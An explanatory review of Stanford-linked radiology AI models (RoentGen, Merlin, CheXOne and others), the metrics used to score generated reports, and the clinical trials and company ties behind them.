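Models can also learn to generate images from text. In *RoentGen*, Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022) retrained Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, on chest X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR. Langlotz and Chaudhari were the last two authors. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with the text encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that used an idea from ConVIRT.

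In training, the program compresses an X-ray into a small grid of numbers and adds random noise *N*. A network receives the noisy grid and the summary section of the report, and produces an estimate *N̂* of the noise. The penalty is the average squared error,

*L* = (1/*hw*) Σ (*N̂* − *N*)²,

where *h* and *w* are the grid's height and width. To draw a new X-ray, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little of it in each of 75 steps, guided by a prompt such as "large right-sided pleural effusion". It then expands the grid into a full image. RoentGen could put fluid on the requested side and in roughly the requested amount. Chambon and colleagues had to turn off Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which kept blocking medical prompts.

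The main purpose was to make more training images. A classifier did 5% better when the team trained it on both real and artificial X-rays than on real ones alone.

*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor that also takes the patient's age, sex and race as input. Chambon, Langlotz and Chaudhari were again co-authors. The team generated 565,154 X-rays, with far more images of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients than the real collection had. They discarded 9.4% of the prompts because other software could not recognize a requested trait, nearly always race, in the images.

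Adding artificial images to the real ones used in training raised classifiers' performance by 2.7% on average. Training on the artificial images first and then on the real ones raised it by 6.5%. This order also reduced the underdiagnosis gap, the difference between patient groups in how often a classifier labels a sick patient healthy, by 19.3%. The tests covered over 137,000 X-rays from five institutions.

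The fairness result warrants some caution because the generator may be exaggerating differences between groups. Software correctly identified patients' race in 98% of the artificial images and 95% of the real ones, and their sex in 100% of the artificial images and 97% of the real ones.

In a 2026 seminar, Langlotz said that training on synthetic data alone "really isn't nearly as good as training on real data", according to Healthcare Innovation's *How Foundation Models Could Transform Radiology AI*. The published results are more favorable to synthetic data. On X-rays from the hospital that supplied the real training images, a classifier trained only on synthetic images had an AUC of 0.756, against 0.772 for one trained on real images. The synthetic-trained classifier did better on three of the four outside collections, but it had more than eight times as many training images and did worse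 with fewer. The image generator had also been trained on real X-rays, so synthetic images are a way to get more out of real data rather than a replacement for it.

### Merlin, a model for CT scans

A chest X-ray is a single flat image, but an abdominal CT scan can have over 300 slices and a report of more than 300 words. *Merlin* (Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended contrastive training to whole CT scans. Chaudhari was the senior author, and Langlotz was one of many co-authors. *Nature* published the paper in March 2026.

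The team trained Merlin on 15,331 Stanford scans, their reports and 1.8 million diagnosis codes from the same hospital visits. The model processes each scan as a whole 3D volume rather than slice by slice. It learned to predict the diagnoses through a standard classification loss and to match scans with reports through a contrastive loss.

The most useful technique was splitting the reports by organ or region. In alternate training steps, Merlin receives only the part about one area, such as the liver, and learns to match it to the right scan. Without this, its average F1 for recognizing 30 findings fell from 0.741 to 0.656. Diagnosis codes helped much less, and Blankemeier and colleagues say they may not be worth collecting where they are hard to get. This supports Zhang and Langlotz's original decision to train on reports. Training took about 160 hours on a single graphics processor, which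 many hospitals could afford.

The team tested Merlin on 752 tasks, but 692 of them involved predicting whether a patient has a given diagnosis code, with an average AUC of 0.812. Merlin could also estimate which apparently healthy patients would develop one of six chronic diseases within five years, with an AUC of 0.757. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026) reports this result as 75%, against 68% for the comparison model. nnU-Net, a standard program for outlining organs, did slightly better than Merlin when both had all the training data, though Merlin did better with a tenth of it. NIH therefore slightly overstates the results when it says Merlin matched or beat specialized models on all tasks.

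Merlin was tested on more than 50,000 scans it had not seen before, by NIH's count. Blankemeier and colleagues list 5,137 from Stanford and 44,098 from three other sites, plus two public collections. The scans from elsewhere provide external validation, a test on patients from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. In one such test, the average F1 for findings dropped from 0.741 to 0.647. Merlin still recognized obvious conditions such as an enlarged spleen, but it did worse on appendicitis, spreading cancer and free air in the abdomen, which are subtle on a scan and dangerous to miss. At the three outside sites, it beat the next-best model by 19.7% on average. It also matched or outperformed models built for chest scans, although it was trained only on abdominal scans.

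Merlin is weakest at writing reports. When the researchers connected it to a language model, it usually put findings under the right organ but tended to leave out abnormalities. In one example, it failed to mention gallstones that were visible on the scan and listed in the radiologist's report. A hurried reader of such a draft could think the scan was normal.

The team released Merlin and its code, along with 25,494 scans and their reports, which people had checked for personal information. NIH reports that the researchers consider the dataset the largest collection of abdominal CT data. Other groups can therefore try to fix Merlin's faults without getting access to a hospital's archive.

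### Models at Microsoft and HOPPR

LLaVA-Rad, which drafts the findings section of a chest X-ray report, is the clearest link between this work and a company, Microsoft. Langlotz's former student Zambrano Chaves was first author, and Lungren, Chaudhari and Langlotz were among the co-authors. An image encoder trained to match X-rays with text passes its output to a language model small enough to run on one graphics processor. This method of training the encoder came from ConVIRT by way of CLIP and Microsoft's medical version of CLIP.

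While Lungren was at Microsoft, the company also released MedImageInsight, which it trained on many kinds of medical images with text and labels. Developers can build their own classifiers on its output. Blankemeier and colleagues found that its F1 score for identifying findings on CT scans was 33.8% lower than Merlin's. But they tested the models on Stanford scans, which favored Merlin, and MedImageInsight is meant for much more than abdominal CT.

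The link to HOPPR is Delbrouck, who works there. HOPPR's platform lets other companies build imaging software from its models. Delbrouck's experience at Stanford is relevant to that, but it doesn't show that HOPPR trains its models in the same way.

### CheXOne and the planned Stanford model

CheXOne, the Stanford center's newest chest X-ray model, generates explanations for its answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Reasoning-Enabled Vision–Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation*. The first author is Yabin Zhang, not Yuhao Zhang of ConVIRT, and Langlotz is the last author. The team started with a small open model from Alibaba and trained it on 14.7 million examples from 30 public datasets.

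About 4.5 million of CheXOne's training examples include a written chain of reasoning. A language model, not a radiologist, wrote this reasoning. It was given the question, the correct answer and the radiologist's report, and wrote steps leading to that answer. In a second stage, CheXOne produced several answers to each question, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. This stage raised accuracy on one set of questions from 89.2% to 96.2%. Reasoning before answering added only about 1.5 points.

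In a study with eleven radiologists, senior doctors compared CheXOne's drafts with those of residents, who are doctors training in radiology. The seniors preferred the resident's draft in 45% of cases and CheXOne's in 30%, and saw no difference in the other 25%. The summary of the results combines the last two figures to describe CheXOne's drafts as "comparable to or better" in 55% of cases. CheXOne did save residents time, as they took 65 seconds on average to edit its draft, compared with 179 to write their own. The seniors' checking time did not change significantly.

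Training on radiologists' reports also introduced a type of error into CheXOne's output. Radiologists often compare a scan with an earlier one, and CheXOne sometimes writes such comparisons when it has been given only one scan.

High scores on questions about X-rays don't prove that a model uses the X-ray. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models by swapping, covering or removing the image. A medical model given only the text of the questions answered 55.3% correctly, a higher score than two of the models that also had the image. CheXOne scores much higher, but only a test without the image would show how much of its lead comes from the X-rays.

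Langlotz's next project is a general radiology model trained on about 1.8 petabytes of images, the figure he had given for all of the Stanford hospital's radiology data. At the 2026 seminar, he described several ways to make this practical. One method, which gives less weight to scans that closely resemble others, reached the same accuracy with about a third of the data. Another aims to stop models from taking shortcuts, such as recognizing a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it.

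The team also has better material for teaching a model to reason. More than 400 radiologists and trainees from 70 countries read over 50,000 chest X-rays and clicked on the areas they were examining. This produced over 100,000 records of how people reach a diagnosis. The first version may handle only flat images, with 3D scans to follow. Langlotz expected some results by the Radiological Society of North America's meeting in November 2026 and hoped to release an open version for noncommercial research within 12 to 18 months of the seminar.

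## How the systems were tested, from report scores to patient trials

The quickest way to test a program that writes radiology reports is to compare its text with a radiologist's report on the same scan. For years researchers did this by counting shared words. BLEU, for example, counts short runs of words that both texts contain, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both. But "pneumothorax is seen" and "no pneumothorax is seen" share nearly all their words and mean opposite things, and a doctor who acted on the wrong one could leave a collapsed lung untreated.

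*Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the radiologist's summary mentions a pneumothorax. A computer summary that wrongly ruled it out scored 0.77 on ROUGE-L because it otherwise kept the radiologist's wording, while a correct summary in different words scored only 0.44. The paper was Yuhao Zhang's doctoral work, and Manning and Langlotz were its last two authors. Zhang's earlier summarizing model had made factual errors in about 30% of its output, too many for hospital use.

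### Rewarding correct facts

The model's task was to condense a report's detailed findings into the short summary that other doctors read first. Zhang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring output more likely:

1. The model writes a summary.
2. The CheXpert labeling software extracts which conditions are present, both from this summary and from the radiologist's.
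3. The program calculates factual accuracy, *s* = (conditions on which the two summaries agree) / (all conditions checked).
4. It combines *s* with the ROUGE-L score into a reward. If the reward is higher than the one for the model's default summary, the program makes the new summary more likely.

The researchers also kept some ordinary training on radiologists' text, so that the summaries stayed readable.

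On Stanford reports, the average F1 for the conditions rose from 55.9 to 64.5. Pneumothorax improved by 13.4 points, while pneumonia hardly changed. Rewarding ROUGE-L alone raised the average to 63.2, so most of the gain did not depend on checking facts.

The same labeling software supplied both the reward and the final score, so the radiologists' opinions matter more than the F1. The software also covers only a few conditions, and it can't detect when the model puts a finding on the wrong side or gets its size wrong. Two radiologists compared summaries of 50 reports. They rated the new model more factually correct than the old one in 31% of comparisons and less correct in 14%. Against summaries written by radiologists, the new model did better in 23% and worse in 28%.

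### RadGraph and its F1 score

*RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) made it possible to check much more of a report. Three radiologists labelled the body parts and observations in 500 chest X-ray reports from the Boston collection, and recorded whether each observation was present, absent or uncertain. They also marked when an observation was located at a body part, when one term modified another, and when one observation suggested another. The scheme adapts an earlier one by Langlotz, who was joint last author with Rajpurkar. Ng, Lungren, Zhang and Chambon were also authors.

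Jain and colleagues then trained a model to do the marking. Its F1 for relations was 0.82 on Boston reports and 0.73 on Stanford reports. Two radiologists who marked the same Stanford reports scored 0.745 against each other, so the model was close to human agreement on that set.

To calculate RadGraph F1, software marks up the generated report and the radiologist's report and counts the matching items. Suppose the radiologist wrote "Small right effusion. No pneumothorax", and the model wrote "Small left effusion. No pneumothorax. Cardiomegaly". In the simplest version, the radiologist's report has four items (small, right, effusion, absent pneumothorax) and the model's has five. Three match, so

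precision = 3/5 = 0.60, recall = 3/4 = 0.75, and F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

That score is rather high for a draft that puts the fluid on the wrong side and wrongly reports an enlarged heart. A stricter version also compares the relations, so "effusion" would no longer match.

In *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (2022), Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, with Langlotz as last author, used such scores as rewards to train a model that writes reports from X-rays. The best reward was an intermediate version, which checks whether an item has any relation but not which one. With the strictest version, only about a fifth of the relations the model generated counted as correct, and the researchers think this gave the model too little reward for producing them.

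The intermediate reward raised the model's RadGraph score from 20.2 to 34.7. More convincingly, it raised a separate score for five common conditions from 44.8 to 62.2. Two radiologists, on average, preferred its reports to those of an earlier model trained with a different factual reward.

Delbrouck and colleagues also found that a model trained only for this score wrote ungrammatical strings such as "left lower right base uper opacities pleural". They prevented this by giving about half the weight to a measure of similarity in meaning. The finished model still correctly reproduced none of the observations that radiologists had marked as uncertain, and it stated 30% of them as definite.

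Stanford and Harvard share the credit for the RadGraph F1 score. Imaging Technology News (2023) reported that Rajpurkar's team at Harvard had designed it, along with RadCliQ, which combines several scores. Both groups built on RadGraph, which Rajpurkar had helped create at Stanford.

In 2023, Delbrouck, Maya Varma, Chambon and Langlotz ran RadSum23, a public competition in summarizing radiology reports. It covered 11 combinations of scan type and body part, with a new set of Stanford chest X-rays for testing. Eleven teams made 112 submissions, and RadGraph F1 was one of the scores.

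### RadGraph-XL and GREEN

The first RadGraph worked only on chest X-ray reports, which are short. *RadGraph-XL* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2024) added 2,300 reports on chest X-rays, chest CT, abdominal CT and brain MRI, in which radiologists marked over 400,000 items. On a test with all four types, F1 for relations rose from 0.453 with the old model to 0.691 with the new one. The two models scored the same on the original chest X-ray test, so the benefit is in the other scans.

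The two radiologists who marked each report agreed on only 54% to 59% of items on average, and a third radiologist settled their disagreements. The tests also measured how well the software extracts facts, which doesn't show that its scores match radiologists' opinions of a report. Delbrouck (2025) released the data to other researchers that September.

*GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to compare the two reports and explain the errors. The team had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports, then trained a smaller open model on its answers. Hospitals can run that model themselves without sending patients' reports to a company. Chaudhari and Delbrouck were the senior authors, and Langlotz was a co-author.

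The model looks for six types of error: a false finding, a missed finding, the wrong location, the wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the radiologist didn't make, and a missed comparison. The score is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors),

or zero if nothing matches. In the effusion example, the model might count the absent pneumothorax as a match, and the wrong side and the invented enlarged heart as two significant errors. GREEN would then be 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33, half the RadGraph score.

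### Do the scores agree with radiologists?

Ostmeier and colleagues tested the scores on 200 pairs of reports in which six radiologists had counted the errors. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 when a score ranks the reports exactly as the radiologists' counts do and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

| Measure | Agreement with radiologists' error counts |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 |
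| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 |
| GREEN | 0.63 |
| Number of errors found by GREEN's model | 0.79 |
| Radiologists with one another | 0.81 |

RadGraph F1 did no better here than ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score it was meant to improve on. GREEN's lead over RadGraph F1 is uncertain. The paper's text gives RadGraph F1 a figure of 0.47 and reports a significant difference, but the table gives 0.57, and with the table's figures the margins of error overlap. The plain error count did much better than any of the scores.

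Two radiologists also chose between pairs of computer-written reports. GREEN's scores matched their preferences 62% of the time, with an error range of 49% to 75%, so GREEN may have done no better than chance.

According to the review *Faithful AI in Medicine*, however, Yu and colleagues found RadGraph F1 more reliable than BLEU or a score based on CheXpert labels. A developer can reasonably use it to discard weak models, but a slightly higher score doesn't show that radiologists would prefer a model's reports.

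### Use in other laboratories

RadGraph F1 has nevertheless become a common metric. *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) calls it the current standard for checking clinical content. In the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google reports a score of 29.5 for its model and 34.6 for Microsoft's MAIRA-2, but warns that the published scores may not be comparable because each team chose its test cases differently. *ReXrank* (2024), a public ranking of 16 models, uses both RadGraph F1 and GREEN.

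Researchers have also tried to fix the score's weaknesses. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a version that compares only the parts of a report about left and right. Physicians also compared the model's reports with the originals without knowing which was which.

Which model ranks first can depend on the score used. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares models on ReXGradient, the X-ray collection from Rajpurkar's laboratory. Langlotz's CheXOne had the best RadGraph F1, and Google's small MedGemma model came first on an automated score for findings and diagnoses. Harrison.Rad came first on a judge-based version of that score, which the model's developers call more reliable.

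*RadMatch* (2026) compares reports finding by finding. On the Boston X-rays, Google's larger MedGemma model averaged 3.31 errors per report, while an empty report, which misses every finding but invents none, would have averaged 2.86. Nobody would want a blank report, so a simple error count should also be interpreted with care.

In all these scores, the radiologist's report counts as the right answer, so a model gets no credit for noticing something the radiologist missed. CheXpert Plus showed that reports leave out many findings. The scores also don't measure whether a doctor would make a better decision with the draft, or whether a patient would live longer. Radiologists are seldom asked to evaluate the drafts. Only four of the 14 models reviewed in *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* had any human evaluation. In one of those evaluations, the AI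 reports averaged 0.29 clinically significant errors per report, compared with 0.10 in the originals.

To learn whether a model's predictions help anyone, researchers have to use the model in care and compare the results with those of care without it. External validation, like Merlin's, can't show this.

### The skeletal age trial

Doctors estimate a child's skeletal age from an X-ray of the hand to see whether the bones are maturing at the usual rate. Eng, Khandwala and colleagues (2021) tested software for this in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Improves Radiologist Performance in Skeletal Age Assessment*, a randomized trial with 93 radiologists at six centers. Langlotz, Lungren and Larson were co-authors. Langlotz and colleagues cite the trial when they describe how clinicians test algorithms from the center's project course.

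The radiologists read 792 examinations with the software's estimate, which they could accept or change, and 739 without it. The researchers compared each reading with the average estimate of four other radiologists who worked without AI. The mean difference was 5.95 months without the software and 5.36 months with it. The share of examinations with a difference of more than a year fell from 13.0% to 9.3%, and the median reading time fell from 142 to 102 seconds.

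Making bone age estimates about 18 days more accurate on average is unlikely to matter to a child, but avoiding some of the large errors might. The results differed between centers, so a hospital can't assume it would get the average benefit. The trial measured agreement with experts and did not follow the children to see whether their treatment or growth changed.

### The coronary calcium trial

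Calcium in the arteries of the heart is a sign of heart disease. Doctors usually measure it with a special CT scan. It is also visible on ordinary chest CTs taken for other reasons, but often no one acts on it. The Stanford algorithm searches those scans for it. Langlotz, Lungren and Ng helped write the paper that introduced the algorithm.

In the NOTIFY-1 trial, reported in *Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium*, Sandhu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of telling patients and their clinicians about calcium found in the coronary arteries. Langlotz was not an author. The team searched old scans of Stanford patients who had no known heart disease and had never been prescribed statins, which lower cholesterol. After further checks of the records, a radiologist confirmed calcium in 173 of 194 patients. The team then compared two randomly assigned groups. In one, the patient and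 the primary care clinician received a notification with a picture of the calcium, while the other group received usual care. Langlotz and colleagues say a patient helped design the notification.

Within six months, 44 of the 86 patients in the notification group had a statin prescription (51%), compared with 6 of 87 in the other group (7%). This is a very large effect, and because patients were assigned at random, it is hard to attribute to other differences between the groups. The algorithm had found calcium in both groups, although Langlotz describes the 7% in Stanford University's 2025 profile as the rate in "the group that didn't use the algorithm". The trial therefore tested notification, and a note from a radiologist might have worked just as well if radiologists had had time to read all the old scans.

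Some patients who are prescribed statins don't take them, and a trial of 173 people over six months is far too small and short to show whether the prescriptions prevented heart attacks. Statins do prevent heart attacks in people at high risk, so a benefit is likely, but its size is unknown. More of the notified patients also had further heart tests (13 against 2), which cost money and can lead to unnecessary procedures.

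Langlotz says in the same profile the algorithm could save "tens or hundreds of thousands of lives". That is an extrapolation from 38 additional prescriptions at one health system. Langlotz and colleagues estimate that such screening could reach 18 million more patients a year. They also say the NIH is funding a study of how the information affects doctors' decisions.

### The pneumonia detector at Intermountain Health

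The third project has the most ambitious outcome measures. In 2024, Langlotz and colleagues reported that Intermountain Health was using a Stanford pneumonia detector at more than a dozen urgent care sites as part of a prospective trial. The trial's outcomes include treatment decisions, whether doctors follow antibiotic guidelines, and deaths. Lungren, Irvin and Ng had worked on the detector with Intermountain researchers.

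Langlotz and colleagues report no results, so the project is evidence that a health system was willing to use the detector, but not yet that it helped patients. They also had a grant for a trial at a second hospital system, which would help show whether any benefit depends on how Intermountain works.

### Bunkerhill Health and other company ties

Stanford licensed the calcium algorithm to Bunkerhill Health, a startup that came out of the center. Langlotz and colleagues mention the startup without naming it. Its founders, David Eng and Nishith Khandwala, co-wrote the papers on the skeletal age trial and NOTIFY-1. The algorithm has FDA clearance and is on sale to hospitals across the United States.

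In the 2024 paper, Langlotz disclosed that he sat on Bunkerhill's board and held stock or stock options in the company, and Larson disclosed that he was a shareholder. Langlotz also listed stock or options in five other companies, and grants or gifts to Stanford from many more. One of these was VinBrain, whose employees co-authored both RadGraph papers.

The group argues that it needs companies to get its work to patients. Langlotz and colleagues say that companies often know more about users' needs than academics do, and have experience with regulators. They also point out that the NIH and industry prefer to fund new methods, while hospitals expect finished products, so few will pay to turn an algorithm into something a clinic can use. This is a good argument for licensing but a weaker one for letting people with a stake in the product test it, because a university can license an algorithm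 and still have outsiders run the trial.

The financial ties don't invalidate NOTIFY-1, because random assignment and a simple outcome (whether a patient has a prescription) leave little room for bias in the main result. The ties are more of a concern for claims that go beyond the data, such as the number of lives saved. The 2025 profile that makes this claim doesn't name the startup or mention Langlotz's interest in it. A larger trial that measured heart attacks and was run by people without shares in Bunkerhill would be much more conclusive.

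Langlotz warned in 2026 that detection tools can slow radiologists down, but he told Imaging Technology News that tools that draft reports save time and effort. The two completed trials suggest that the effect on radiologists' time depends on the task. The skeletal age software helped with a measurement that radiologists had to make anyway, and saved them 40 seconds. The calcium software gave them 194 old scans to check, 21 of which were false alarms.
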